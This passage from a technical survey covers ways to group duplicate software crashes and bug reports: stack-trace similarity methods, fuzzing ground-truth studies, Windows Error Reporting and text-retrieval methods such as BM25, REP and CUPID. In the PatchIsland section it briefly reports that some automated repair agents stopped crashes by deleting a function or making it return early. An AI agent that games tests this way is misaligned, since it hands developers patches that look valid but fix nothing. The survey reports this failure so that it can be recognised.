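ReBucket can group crashes incorrectly when the fault is deep in the stack. It merged two Microsoft Visio crashes that had the same top eleven frames and a similarity of 0.93, although their twelfth frames differed and contained two different bugs. Dang and colleagues say such cases affect fewer than 5% of stacks.

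### Rare frames and whole groups

ReBucket gives every function at the same depth the same weight, unless the function is on the immune list. But some functions appear in almost every trace, so sharing one of them is weak evidence that two crashes have the same cause. In *TraceSim*, Vasiliev, Koznov and colleagues (2020) gave rare functions more weight. They built the method at JetBrains, where 72% of the crash reports for the company's main programming platform were duplicates.

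TraceSim weights each frame by multiplying a position weight by a rarity weight. The position weight is 1/i^α, where *i* is the frame's position, counting from 1 at the top, and α is learned. To get the rarity weight, TraceSim takes the logarithm of the total number of traces divided by the number that contain the frame, then applies an S-shaped function that maps the result to between 0 and 1, with very common frames near 0.

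The program next looks for the set of edits with the lowest total weight that turns one stack into the other. Inserting or deleting a frame adds that frame's weight to the total, and replacing a frame adds the weights of both the old and the new one. The similarity is 1 minus the ratio of this total to the combined weight of all the frames in both stacks.

For P and Q, the lowest-weight edit deletes C and inserts X. If α is 1 and every function is equally rare, with a rarity weight of 1, the edit's weight is 1/3 + 1/2 = 0.83. The total weight of the frames is 3.67, so the similarity is 0.77. If A is instead a logging function found in nearly every trace, its weight is practically 0. The edit's weight stays the same, but the total weight falls to 1.67 and the similarity to 0.5, because much of the original similarity came from the match on A.

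Vasiliev and colleagues tested TraceSim on 6,431 pairs of reports that JetBrains developers had compared by hand. They measured the chance that a random duplicate pair scores higher than a random non-duplicate pair, which would be 0.5 for guessing. TraceSim scored 0.79 and ReBucket 0.70. Removing the rarity weight lowered TraceSim's score to 0.69, while removing the position weight lowered it only to 0.76, so rarity mattered more than position. These pairs are probably harder than average, since JetBrains groups most reports automatically.

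TraceSim compares two traces, but a new report has to join a bucket that may hold hundreds. Most systems pick the bucket with the single most similar trace. *Aggregation of Stack Trace Similarities for Crash Report Deduplication* (Karasov, Khvorov and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which this method picks the wrong bucket. The new trace's best match scored 4,211 on the similarity measure, but that match was unlike the other traces in its bucket. The best match in the correct bucket scored 4,044.

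Their model uses the new trace's similarity to every member of a group, along with the members' dates, because a group can drift over time and its recent traces may represent it better. It combines them in a simple weighted sum. The share of reports for which it ranked the right group first was 15 percentage points higher than with existing methods on data from NetBeans, a programming tool, and 8 points higher on JetBrains data. Letting several of the nearest traces vote, without using dates, gained only 4 and 2 points. The closest single match was still the most useful input.

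### Language models

*S3M* (Khvorov, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first stack-trace comparison to use deep learning. Its neural network learns from examples which traces belong together, so nobody has to write a similarity formula. *Stack Trace-Based Crash Deduplication with Transformer Adaptation* (Al Mamun, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) compared S3M with older methods on four public collections of reports. S3M ranked duplicates less well than TraceSim on all four, and less well than ReBucket on two.

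Al Mamun and colleagues propose a method called dedupT. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and works as follows:

1. It removes repeated frames and keeps the top ones, usually ten. An earlier study had found that when the fix for a bug changed a function in the trace, that function was among the top ten frames about 90% of the time.
2. It cleans up the punctuation, marks each frame's position and feeds all the frames to the transformer together. The transformer turns them into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the whole trace.
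3. Before use, the transformer trains on pairs of traces from reports that people have already sorted. The training moves the embeddings of duplicates closer together and those of non-duplicates further apart.
4. A second, smaller network compares the new report's embedding with that of each old report and gives the pair a score. If a report contains several traces, the program combines the best-matching one with the average of them all.
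5. Each bucket receives the score of its best-matching report, and the program lists the buckets from the highest score to the lowest.

The transformer can recognise duplicates that share few frames. Two NetBeans reports of the same bug shared only four frames, beneath different exceptions and calls, so counting or aligning frames would give them a low score. After training, their embeddings had a similarity of 0.89, while an unrelated trace scored 0.31. The last step, however, goes back to scoring a bucket by its closest member, the rule that Karasov and colleagues had improved on.

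This table gives the share of test reports for which each method put the right bucket first.

| Source of reports | ReBucket | TraceSim | dedupT |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetBeans | 62.2% | 62.3% | 68.1% |
| Eclipse | 67.3% | 68.5% | 72.0% |
| Gnome | 50.0% | 64.3% | 67.6% |
| Ubuntu | 56.8% | 68.6% | 74.4% |

dedupT is best everywhere, but the gains over TraceSim are between 3 and 6 percentage points, and it still puts a wrong bucket first for between a quarter and a third of the reports. Most of its advantage comes from training on stack traces. With an untrained transformer it put the right NetBeans bucket first for only 59.7% of reports, fewer than ReBucket did.

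Because dedupT produces a ranking, a developer still has to decide whether the new crash belongs in any of the suggested buckets. Al Mamun and colleagues measured how much work this takes on 100 reports from Eclipse, another programming tool. An annotator opened the suggested buckets in order, up to the tenth, and stopped on finding a match. The annotator correctly matched 89 reports with dedupT's rankings and 77 with TraceSim's, and dedupT's required inspecting fewer buckets (198 against 305) and took less time (120 minutes against 172).

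The annotator was the paper's first author, although the software hid which method had produced each ranking. The annotator judged matches by the exception type and the top ten frames, which is largely the evidence dedupT uses. The study therefore shows that dedupT saves time finding a similar trace, but not how long a developer would need to establish that two crashes have the same cause.

Grouping crashes may not always require training data. GPTrace, Herter and colleagues' method, uses embeddings from a general-purpose model without further training. It combines embeddings of the stack trace and a memory-error report, then looks for dense clusters. On more than 300,000 crashes from 14 programs, its average F-measure was 94%, against 76% for Crashwalk's stack hashing. The two were equally good at keeping different bugs apart, so the improvement came from less often splitting crashes from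 the same bug into separate groups. Four of the programs were easy tests because each had only one bug, and a method that merged everything would have scored perfectly on them.

Al Mamun and colleagues had less success with a general-purpose approach. They retrieved 20 candidates with an untrained embedding model and asked GPT-4o to rank them. It ranked the right bucket first for 43% of the Ubuntu reports. GPT-4o could not choose a bucket that the retrieval had missed, and it dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of what current models could do.

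Newer systems go beyond comparing traces and have a language model look for the cause. *Automatic, Expressive, and Scalable Fuzzing with Stitching* (2026) describes an agent that reduces each crashing input to a minimal example and writes a report on the probable root cause. The agent keeps all its earlier reports and marks a new crash as a duplicate if one of them gives the same cause.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, tested this kind of judgement more directly. Their benchmark asks AI agents to find bugs in Windows, and each agent must submit an explanation of the fault and a program that causes the crash. The system reruns the program on fresh virtual machines. A language model, GPT-6 Sol, then reads the explanation, the stack traces from the reruns and the earlier reports. It applies the remedy criterion,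 marking two reports as duplicates only if they share the earliest faulty operation, so that one minimal fix would stop both crashes.

In a test on 48 reports of ten known bugs, comparing stack traces produced 20 groups, even with irrelevant frames removed. The language model identified all 48 reports as duplicates in each of three attempts. When Kim and colleagues paired 30 real crashes with deliberately wrong explanations, the model rejected all 30 explanations.

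The duplicate test did not include different bugs with similar crashes, so a judge that merged too readily could have passed it. Human review of the model's decisions in the benchmark itself gives better evidence on false merges. Reviewers reversed none of its 27 merges in the main experiment. In a second experiment, they reversed seven of 70 and added seven that the model had missed.

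## How often crash grouping is wrong

To count a method's mistakes, researchers need to know which crashes share a cause. Developers' own groupings are convenient but incomplete. When an annotator for Al Mamun and colleagues matched Eclipse crashes by hand, some matches contradicted the developers' labels, so either the annotator had erred or the developers had never linked two related failures. Klees and colleagues used a firmer basis, the remedy criterion applied with hindsight. They took an old version of a program whose developers had since fixed most of its bugs, and gave two crashes the same label if the same fix stopped both.

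### Nine bugs behind 57,142 crashes

Klees and colleagues reviewed 32 papers to check how researchers compare fuzzers, the tools that crash programs with random inputs. A good fuzzer finds many bugs, but it reports crashes, and one bug can cause thousands of them. Seven of the papers removed duplicates by stack hash and seven by coverage profile, a record of the jumps a program makes between blocks of code as it runs. The fuzzer AFL counts a crash as "unique" if the run made a jump absent from every earlier crash, or skipped a jump present in all of them. Suppose a program calls a faulty function from two places, one for inputs that begin with "a" and one for all other inputs. AFL would count two unique crashes for this one bug.

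The test program was `cxxfilt`, a small utility that turns the names C++ compilers generate back into readable ones. In repeated 24-hour runs, AFL and a variant called AFLFast produced 57,142 crashing inputs that passed AFL's test for uniqueness. Klees and colleagues then rebuilt `cxxfilt` after each later change to its source code and ran every input on all 812 resulting versions, about 46 million runs. If an input stopped crashing the program after a change, they labelled it with the bug that change had fixed.

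Nine fixes accounted for all but about 100 of the crashes. Counting by coverage profile would have given more than 6,300 "bugs" for every real one. Hashes of the top three stack frames gave 595 "bugs", or about 66 for every real one.

Both figures are somewhat inflated. They pool all the runs, but AFL determines uniqueness within each run. The 595 also counts a hash once for every bug that produced it. But 495 of the hashes each came from only one bug, so even without double counting there were at least 55 hashes per bug. Klees and colleagues put the average within a single run at about 46.

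| Bug | Crashing inputs | Stack hashes | Hashes shared with other bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 31,103 | 362 | 19 |
| D | 12,672 | 159 | 40 |
| E | 12,118 | 15 | 11 |
| H | 568 | 1 | 0 |
| F | 232 | 15 | 14 |
| A | 228 | 9 | 7 |
| C | 106 | 24 | 3 |
| I | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Stack hashing worked perfectly for bug H, whose 568 crashes all had the same hash. It split bug B into 362 pieces.

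The last column shows the false merges. About 16% of all hashes came from more than one bug, but the rate was higher for most of the nine bugs. The overall figure is low because bug B supplied over half of the hashes and shared few of them. Bug F shared 14 of its 15 hashes, and bug G shared all of its hashes. When each bug counts equally, an average of 43% of a bug's hashes were shared with another bug.

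In five cases, Klees and colleagues found a bug that had shown up in just one crash, and that crash had the same hash as crashes from another bug. A tool that keeps one crash per hash can therefore discard the only evidence of a bug.

The errors also affected the comparison between the two fuzzers. AFLFast found far more "unique" crashes than AFL (p = 10⁻¹⁰) but only slightly more bugs per run, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.066). A researcher who counted crashes would have concluded that AFLFast was clearly better, based on evidence that mostly reflected duplicates.

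### Why no number of frames is safe

An engineer can't always fix crash grouping by changing how many frames are compared. Comparing three frames gave the right answer in Klees and colleagues' `format` example, but *FuzzerAid* (Joshy and Le, 2022) gives an example where no number of frames does.

Their program contains two bugs. In the first, a function called `bug` frees a piece of memory and then calls `trigger`, which tries to read it. The program can reach this fault through either `foo` or `bar`. In the second, `main` passes a memory address that it never set, and `trigger` fails when it uses the address.

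| Crash | Stack, from the top down |
|---|---|
| First bug, through `foo` | `trigger`, `bug`, `foo`, `main` |
| First bug, through `bar` | `trigger`, `bug`, `bar`, `main` |
| Second bug | `trigger`, `bug`, `foo`, `main` |

Hashing one or two frames merges all three crashes. Hashing three or four separates the two crashes of the first bug and groups one of them with the crash from the second bug, which is both a false split and a false merge. No method that uses only these function names can do better, because the first and third stacks are identical. Those two crashes differ in what the program did to the memory beforehand, which the stack doesn't record.

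### How the labels could be wrong

A crash can disappear without anyone fixing the bug. A program that reads past the end of an array crashes only if the operating system forbids access to that memory, so an unrelated change that moves data may hide the fault. To guard against this, Klees and colleagues compiled every version of `cxxfilt` with two sanitizers, tools that add checks for such errors, and treated any error report as a crash even if the program could have continued.

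One change to the code may also contain several fixes, which would give different bugs the same label. Klees and colleagues read every change that had stopped a crash and judged whether it contained more than one fix. Only one did, and they split it into five.

Some doubt remains, partly because sanitizers don't catch every memory error. Four inputs stopped crashing after changes that had no visible connection to the fault, so Klees and colleagues left the cause of those crashes as unknown. They also concede that another reader might divide the fixes differently.

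These doubts hardly affect the main result. If every one of the nine fixes had really covered two bugs, stack hashing would still have produced 33 hashes per bug. The 16% figure for false merges is less certain, because mistakes in how Klees and colleagues labeled the bugs could have made it too high or too low. If they gave one bug two labels, a hash that rightly joined its crashes would look like a false merge. If they gave two bugs the same label, a hash that wrongly joined them would look correct. The figure also comes from a single program.

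Labels can also be wrong in benchmarks that many researchers reuse. Herter and colleagues tested GPTrace on a collection with 61 bug labels. Earlier users had found that some of the labels shared a root cause, and Herter and colleagues found another whose inputs all appeared under two other labels as well. Merging or removing the faulty labels left 54, so about one label in nine had been redundant. A method that correctly grouped those crashes together would have scored lower on the original labels. Herter and colleagues then dropped four more bugs because they could not reproduce the crashes, which left 50.

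### Later tests against known bugs

Joshy and Le's tool, also called FuzzerAid, tries to isolate the fault before comparing crashes. It records the code that ran before a crash, then deletes as many statements as it can while the rest still crashes in the same place and in the same way. For one bug in the text-based web browser w3m, this cut 80,000 lines of code to fewer than 100. FuzzerAid then runs the other crashing inputs on this miniature program. Inputs that make it fail in the same way join the group, and an input that fits no existing miniature gets a new one. Finally, the tool merges miniatures if a score based on their code and call stacks reaches 0.7.

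Joshy and Le tested this on 3,020 crashes from 15 bugs in four programs, and used the developers' patches to label the crashes. FuzzerAid grouped 2,995 of them correctly (99.1%) and put none in a wrong group. It left out the other 25 because it could not build a working miniature for them. It made 17 groups for the 15 bugs because two pairs of miniatures fell just short of the merging threshold.

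Joshy and Le's crashes were probably easier to sort than a fuzzer's usual output. They started from a known crash for each bug and had AFL produce variations on it. Klees and colleagues had already called a similar procedure unrepresentative when another team used it. Joshy and Le also drew at most 250 crashes from the set generated for each bug, which made the groups more equal in size. Every bug had at least 67 crashes, so the test included no bug with as few as bug G, which had two.

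The table compares the number of groups in the three experiments.

| Experiment | Method | Bugs | Groups | Groups per bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klees and colleagues | Coverage profile | 9 | 57,044 | 6,338 |
| | Hash of top 3 frames | 9 | 595 | 66 |
| Joshy and Le | Coverage profile | 15 | 1,276 | 85 |
| | Hash of top 5 frames | 15 | 159 | 11 |
| | Hash of top frame | 15 | 40 | 2.7 |
| | FuzzerAid | 15 | 17 | 1.1 |
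| Herter and colleagues | Hash of whole trace | 50 | 1,213 | 24 |
| | Igor | 50 | 40 | 0.8 |
| | GPTrace | 50 | 75 | 1.5 |

Joshy and Le got less poor results from coverage profiles partly because they used a stricter version, which keeps only the smallest set of crashes that still covers every recorded jump.

The number of groups can be misleading, because false merges cancel out false splits. Igor looks for the shortest route to each crash and compares the routes. Its 40 groups were closer to the true 50 than GPTrace's 75, but its grouping was much worse, with an average F-measure of 72% against 94%. On average, each bug shared a group with crashes from 2.5 other bugs under Igor and 0.7 under GPTrace. In Joshy and Le's test, hashing the top frame gave the second most accurate count, after FuzzerAid, but both it and hashing five frames put the two bugs in the file-compression library libarchive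 into a single group.

Error rates vary widely from one program to the next. In Herter and colleagues' test, 825 of the 1,213 stack hashes came from one program, `xmllint`, which had eight bugs. Of the four programs with only one bug, hashing correctly produced a single group for two and split the others into 99 and 121 groups. The number of false splits depended on how many different routes through the program led to the crash. Herter and colleagues found no clear link between the number of false splits and the type of bug. A team therefore can't assume that an error rate measured on someone else's program will hold for its own.

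Hashing whole traces caused few false merges here. In 12 of the 14 programs the hashes almost never mixed bugs, but in the other two about 15% of crashes were in a group made up mainly of another bug's crashes. These results measure something different from Klees and colleagues' 16%, so they aren't directly comparable, even though they look better. Herter and colleagues count crashes, so a bug with two crashes among thousands could be merged into another bug's group and barely change their score. Klees and colleagues count hashes, which gives rare bugs more weight.

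### Grouping crashes by trying the fix

If fixes make good labels, a system could also use them to sort new crashes as they arrive. *PatchIsland* (2026) describes an automatic repair system that reruns each new crash on programs containing the system's earlier patches. If one of those patches stops the crash, the system treats the crash as a duplicate. Whenever the system creates a new patch, it also tests the patch on the crashes still waiting in the queue.

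This avoids the stack, but a bad patch can group crashes wrongly. PatchIsland can check that a patch stops the crash and passes the program's tests, but that doesn't prove the patch is correct. Its developers noticed that some of their repair agents simply removed a function or made it return early. Such a patch stops every crash inside the function, so two unrelated bugs there would look like one. They also warn of a "superman patch", which fixes several issues at once. Klees and colleagues could read each fix and split it where necessary, but an automatic system that relies on its own patches has no such check.

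Wrong links of this kind can waste developers' time. PatchIsland's test bugs came from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for automatic bug-finding systems held by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in another survey titled *SoK*, describe the scoring. A correct patch earned up to 6 points. Grouping the findings that belonged to one bug could gain or lose up to 7, because the organisers judged that a wrong link wastes more of a developer's time than any other mistake.

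### Errors in Windows Error Reporting

Crash reports from real users rarely have reliable labels, but Microsoft's engineers could estimate how often their system split one bug across buckets. Glerum and colleagues used reports from an early version of Office 2010 that 9,000 Microsoft employees had installed. They counted as suspect any report that was outside its bug's main bucket or alone in its bucket. Programmers discovered the first kind when they investigated a second bucket and found the same bug again, which Dang and colleagues later called the "second bucket problem".

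| Program | Total suspect reports | Reports in a second bucket | Reports alone in a bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint | 36.8% | 30.6% | 6.2% |
| Word | 28.1% | 19.3% | 8.8% |
| Excel | 21.6% | 17.2% | 4.4% |
| Outlook | 17.7% | 7.7% | 10.0% |

All of these figures are shares of reports. Dang and colleagues repeat the Outlook figure as a share of buckets, which makes the problem look much smaller. A bucket with one report counts as a whole bucket but only one report, so the share of buckets with one report must be higher than 10%. Glerum and colleagues also found that a quarter of Outlook's reports were spread across 93% of its buckets. If both figures describe the same reports, more than half of Outlook's buckets contained just one report.

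Glerum and colleagues present the totals as upper limits. They assumed that every report alone in its bucket was misplaced, because in their ten years of experience real bugs had always turned up more than once. That assumption is reasonable for a system with a billion computers, but not for a short fuzzing run, where a lone crash may be the only sign of a real bug.

They thought false merges were much rarer. As they improved their rules, they re-sorted old Windows kernel crash reports, and at most 3.7% of the reports moved to a different bucket in any month. But this figure counts only the mistakes that the new rules corrected. It may also be low partly because people seldom looked for false merges, which are harder to notice. A programmer can spot a false split by recognising a familiar bug in a second bucket, but finding a false merge requires examining several reports from the same bucket.

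Microsoft's *Microspeak* (2020), a guide to the company's jargon by the Windows engineer Raymond Chen, names both errors. "Bucket spray" happens when a bucket's label includes a changing detail, such as a timestamp, a line number or a randomly generated identifier. Because Windows Error Reporting files a bug automatically only when a bucket has enough reports, a fault that occurs tens of thousands of times a day can go unfiled if each occurrence gets its own bucket. The opposite error is a "bucket bug", where many different failures receive the same label. In Chen's example, badly organised error handling caused the system to blame every unexpected error on the function that converts such errors into error codes.

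Chen also describes a false split that happens over time, called "failure shift". A change to the system alters the label of an existing bug, so reports stop arriving in the old bucket and start arriving in a new one. The old bug appears to have disappeared and a new one to have replaced it. The team then searches recent changes for the source of the new bug, and eventually discovers that none of them introduced it.

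## How duplicate bug reports are found from their text

Many bug reports contain no stack trace, only a user's description in ordinary words, and different users describe the same bug differently. *Advaita* (Kumar, Madanu and colleagues, 2020) quotes two Firefox reports that the developers had linked as one bug. One user could no longer "highlight a large chunk of history" to delete it, and another could no longer select several items at once.

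Zhang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Duplicate Bug Report Detection*, mention duplicate bug reports that developers took thousands of days to recognise, after as many as 230 comments from 75 people.

Software for finding duplicate bug reports usually ranks earlier reports, and a person checks the top of the list to decide whether the new one is a duplicate. Mozilla's bug tracker, Bugzilla, shows users this list before they submit a report. For its code editor VS Code, Microsoft has used a bot that posts up to five possible duplicates after a user submits a report.

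### Shared words and learned similarity

Suppose a user of the clinic's program reports "Winter appointments print an hour late". The clinic already has 1,000 reports, including these three:

| | Earlier report | Same bug? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | January list shows 10:00 instead of 9:00 | Yes |
| 2 | Winter appointments missing from print queue | No |
| 3 | Patient names print too small | No |

The simplest methods look for shared words and give rare words more weight. A common formula, BM25, scores an earlier report *d* against a new report *q* by adding up one term for each word *t* that they share:

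score(q, d) = Σₜ IDF(t) · f · (k₁ + 1) ÷ (f + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| ÷ L))

- IDF(*t*) is the word's rarity weight, roughly the logarithm that TraceSim takes for each frame.
- *f* is how often the word occurs in *d*.
- |*d*| is the length of *d*, and *L* is the average length of a report.
- *k*₁ limits how much a repeated word can add, and *b* sets how strongly the formula penalises long reports. Typical values are 1.5 and 0.75.

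A word that occurs once in a report of average length adds only its rarity weight to the score. If "winter" occurs in 10 of the 1,000 reports, "print" in 100 and "appointments" in 500, their weights are 4.6, 2.3 and 0.7. Report 2 shares all three words and scores 7.6, report 3 scores 2.3, and report 1, the real duplicate, scores 0.

REP, a method from 2011, uses a version of BM25 that weights the summary and the description separately. It scores single words and pairs of neighbouring words, then adds points if the two reports name the same product, component or type, or have a similar priority or version. REP learns its 19 parameters from old duplicates. In the clinic's case, the word pair "winter appointments" would raise report 2's score even further, but report 1 would gain some points if both users had filed their reports under "printed lists".

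Neural networks can match reports on more than exact words. One called SABD compares each word in one report with the whole other report before producing a score. With enough examples, such a network can learn that "January" and "winter" are related, which would help with report 1.

Reports with similar meanings can still describe different bugs. *Cutting Away the Confusion From Crowdtesting* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from a sports app. Two testers reported that they pressed a button to share a rope-skipping record and the sharing failed. Their descriptions are nearly interchangeable, but the screenshots show that one was sharing a ranking and the other a single record. These were separate bugs, and a program that read only the descriptions would probably merge them.

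### Recall rate at k and what it leaves out

Researchers mostly score these rankings by recall rate at *k*:

RR@k = nₖ ÷ m

Here *m* is the number of test reports that developers have marked as duplicates, and *nₖ* is the number of those for which the right bucket appears among the first *k* suggestions. Suppose there are four duplicates, and the right bucket comes second for one, fourth for another, eighth for a third and outside the top ten for the last. RR@1 is then 0, RR@5 is 0.5 and RR@10 is 0.75.

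RR@k leaves out reports of new bugs, so the program's suggestions for those reports, which are all wrong, don't lower it. Wrong suggestions listed alongside a right one don't lower it either, so a list of ten with one correct entry counts as a complete success.

This is a reasonable way to score a tool whose user reads the list, since a useless list wastes only a minute or two of that person's time. It is a poor way to judge whether the program could close duplicates by itself, because wrongly closing a report of a new bug may hide the bug from everyone.

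The risk depends heavily on how common duplicates are. The table shows the results for 1,000 reports if a hypothetical program flags 80% of duplicates and mistakenly flags 10% of new bugs.

| | 5% are duplicates | 50% are duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates flagged | 40 of 50 | 400 of 500 |
| New bugs flagged by mistake | 95 of 950 | 50 of 500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 30% | 89% |

The program is equally good in both columns. If only 5% of reports are duplicates, it can wrongly flag no more than about one new bug in 200 for 90% of its flags to be right.

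Kumar and colleagues tested their classifier, Advaita, on Firefox data in which about half the reports were duplicates. Its precision was 87% and its recall 86%, which implies that it wrongly flagged roughly one in eight non-duplicates. If only one report in ten were a duplicate and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than half of its flags would be correct. Its precision would be even lower in practice, because it compares each new report with every earlier report about the same component, and most of those pairs are not duplicates.

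*Automated Duplicate Bug Report Detection in Large Open Bug Repositories* (2025) also uses methods that decide whether a report is a duplicate, rather than only ranking possible matches. They accept a match if its score passes a threshold, and their accuracy on an Eclipse project ranges from the high 70s to the low 90s in percent. Accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the reports are duplicates. In Zhang, Han and colleagues' Eclipse data, 5.2% of reports were duplicates, so a program that called every report new would have been right about 95% of the time.

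### Old methods and new ones on the same data

Published recall rates did not rise steadily. In Wang and colleagues' survey of earlier work, the best RR@10 is 38% for a method from 2007, 86% for one from 2012 and 53% for one from 2016. The methods were tested on different reports, so comparing these figures reveals little about which was best.

Zhang, Han and colleagues therefore tested three ways the choice of data might bias the results, using REP, SABD and an older neural network called Siamese Pair.

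The first was the age of the reports. Most studies relied on reports from before 2014, so Zhang, Han and colleagues compared the methods' scores on reports from 2012–2014 with their scores on reports from 2018–2020, for both Eclipse and Mozilla. The difference was statistically significant in five of the six combinations of method and project, and it remained when they trained the methods on equal numbers of pairs. Newer reports aren't always harder, since the methods scored lower on the old reports from Mozilla.

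The second was state, meaning whether a report's fields are original or corrected. Developers correct reports after they are filed, and about a quarter of Mozilla's were later moved to a different component. A method tested on corrected reports might benefit from information that wasn't available when they were filed. Zhang, Han and colleagues restored the original fields and found no significant difference in the results.

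The third was the tracker, the system that stores the reports. Bugzilla has many fixed fields, Jira has fewer, and GitHub has essentially none beyond the text. The tracker made a significant difference in all but one case.

They then built a benchmark from recent reports in all three trackers. They trained the methods on reports from 2018 and 2019 and tested them on finding matches for duplicates from 2020, with one year's reports as candidates.

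| Project | Tracker | Closed reports | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eclipse | Bugzilla | 27,583 | 5.2% |
| Mozilla | Bugzilla | 193,587 | 10.4% |
| Hadoop | Jira | 14,016 | 2.7% |
| Spark | Jira | 9,579 | 3.7% |
| Kibana | GitHub | 17,016 | 2.8% |
| VS Code | GitHub | 62,092 | 7.0% |

REP, by then about ten years old, did best on most projects. Its RR@10 was on average 22.3% higher than that of SABD, the best neural network. On the two projects with the most reports, Mozilla and VS Code, SABD roughly matched REP on the first and beat it by 9% on the second. SABD probably did better there because it had more training data, with 9,008 duplicate pairs from VS Code compared with only 328 from Hadoop.

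On Eclipse, REP ranked the right bucket first for 46% of duplicates and in the top ten for 72%. The top-ten figure fell to 57% without the descriptions and to 61% without the summaries. Leaving out the product, component or priority lowered it by at most 3 percentage points, so nearly all the useful evidence was in the text.

Zhang, Han and colleagues also compared these methods with two tools developers already used. One was Bugzilla's built-in search, which looks for earlier reports containing any word from the new report's summary. This crude method beat two of the five research methods on every project. Those two had originally been tested on deciding whether given pairs of reports were duplicates, which is much easier than finding one match among thousands. REP's RR@10 was still 22% to 63% higher than the built-in search's, depending on the project.

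The VS Code bot did better than most research methods, but REP and SABD beat its RR@5 by 8% to 10%. The comparison probably favoured the bot, because it left out duplicates for which the bot had made no suggestion. The bot may also have influenced some of the labels. In one example from Zhang, Han and colleagues, the evidence that a report is a duplicate is that the person who filed it agreed with the bot's suggestion.

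Speed matters if the list has to appear while someone is typing. REP took a quarter of a second per report on Mozilla, and SABD took nearly 13 seconds.

More recent data doesn't suggest that off-the-shelf language tools have solved the problem. *GitBugs* (Patil, Tao and Jadon, 2025) presents over 150,000 reports from nine projects. The researchers ranked candidates by their summaries alone, using Sentence-BERT, a general-purpose network that turns sentences into embeddings. For 300 test reports, recall at ten was 0.61. They also take this as a sign of high precision, but recall doesn't measure precision.

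### Keywords from a language model

It would be difficult to have a language model read every pair of reports and judge whether they describe the same bug, because there are so many pairs. The Kibana test year has 7,167 reports, and comparing each with a year's worth of earlier ones would take tens of millions of queries. A model given one pair at a time also can't take into account which words are common across the whole collection.

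Zhang, Irsan and colleagues (2023), in *CUPID*, avoid both problems by using the model only to tidy up the new report. CUPID works in three steps:

1. It selects reports whose description contains a web address or a dotted name such as `com.example.MyClass`, which often come from logs and stack traces. This covers roughly half of the reports.
2. It asks GPT-3.5 to pick out the keywords from the summary and description, and replaces the original text with them.
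3. It gives the result to REP, which ranks the earlier reports as usual.

The description in one Hadoop bug report consisted entirely of error messages from a failed build. REP matched it with an unrelated report that was also full of error messages. After GPT-3.5 reduced the text to about a dozen terms, such as "Javadoc" and "HTML5", REP ranked the actual duplicate in the top ten.

| Project | Duplicates tested | REP, RR@10 | CUPID, RR@10 |
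|---|---|---|---|
| Spark | 81 | 0.556 | 0.602 |
| Hadoop | 92 | 0.609 | 0.637 |
| Kibana | 184 | 0.620 | 0.654 |

The gains are small in absolute terms, at about four more duplicates found on Spark, three on Hadoop and six on Kibana. Part of the benefit may not require a language model. When Zhang, Irsan and colleagues chose the keywords for Spark with a simple rarity formula, REP ranked the right bucket first slightly more often than with GPT-3.5's keywords (38% against 36%), though it found fewer duplicates in the top ten.

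Reducing a report to keywords can also remove the text needed to match it to its duplicate. REP matched one Spark report to its duplicate using similar test output in both. GPT-3.5 left that output out of its keywords, and CUPID missed the match. For a Kibana report, GPT-3.5 kept "Firefox" as a keyword, and CUPID's first suggestion was an unrelated bug in Firefox.

CUPID would not help with the clinic's report either, because extracting keywords removes noise but does not add the words the other person used. The keywords would be something like "winter", "appointments" and "hour late", and REP would still find none of them in "January list shows 10:00 instead of 9:00".

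### Duplicates in different words

Word-matching methods do poorly when people describe the same technical problem in different terms, a long-known weakness that Nguyen and colleagues point out in *Duplicate Bug Report Detection with a Combination of Information Retrieval and Topic Modeling*. An agent that rewrites a failed approach creates much the same difficulty, because the wording changes while the underlying mistake stays.

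Jahan and Rahman (2022), in *Towards Understanding the Impacts of Textual Dissimilarity on Duplicate Bug Report Detection*, measured how much wording affects the detection of duplicates. They collected 92,854 reports from Eclipse, Firefox and a group of mobile browser projects, and used three versions of a measure to calculate how much text each pair of known duplicates shared. They called a pair dissimilar if it was in the bottom quarter on all three versions, and similar if it was in the top quarter on all three.

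Jahan and Rahman say that 19% to 23% of duplicates could be dissimilar. That range is not evidence of how common the problem is, because it follows largely from the definition, which could never count more than 25% of duplicates as dissimilar. The similarity scores are more informative. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median pair of duplicates scored only 0.05 to 0.07 for shared single words, so even ordinary duplicates have little wording in common by this measure.

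The table shows the recall rates for BM25.

| Project | RR@10, similar | RR@10, dissimilar | RR@100, similar | RR@100, dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eclipse | 43% | 41% | 63% | 53% |
| Firefox | 40% | 27% | 58% | 47% |
| Mobile | 48% | 36% | 78% | 60% |

The drop in the top ten is 12 or 13 percentage points on two projects and only 2 on Eclipse. For dissimilar duplicates, the match is missing from the first hundred suggestions in 40% to 53% of cases.

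A neural network also did worse on dissimilar pairs, with an F-measure 8 to 11 percentage points lower. On Eclipse, it separated duplicates from other pairs slightly worse than guessing would. Training its word embeddings on bug reports instead of general text raised the F-measure for dissimilar pairs on all three projects, by up to 6.6 points, but the score for similar pairs fell by 7.2 points on Eclipse and 4.3 points on the mobile projects.

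Jahan and Rahman read 300 pairs to find out why the texts differed. Some reports left out the steps to reproduce the bug, which were present in 87% of the similar group but only 55% of the dissimilar one. Every report described what had gone wrong, but those descriptions were 83% alike in similar pairs and 38% alike in dissimilar ones.

Sometimes the two users had seen different things. In one pair of mobile bug reports, the first user wrote that a toolbar shouldn't hide on a page too short to scroll, and the second wrote that the markers around selected text appear in the wrong place. Both problems have the same cause, but the reports share only three keywords.

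Zhang, Han and colleagues found the same problem among 50 duplicates that REP, SABD and Siamese Pair had all missed. In one VS Code pair, one user wrote that items "overlap" and another wrote that the program loads them twice, and only the screenshots made it clear that the reports were related. In a Hadoop pair, the reports described failures in two different parts of the code that were caused by the same fault. Zhang, Han and colleagues doubt that even an experienced developer would have recognised that pair as duplicates from the reports.

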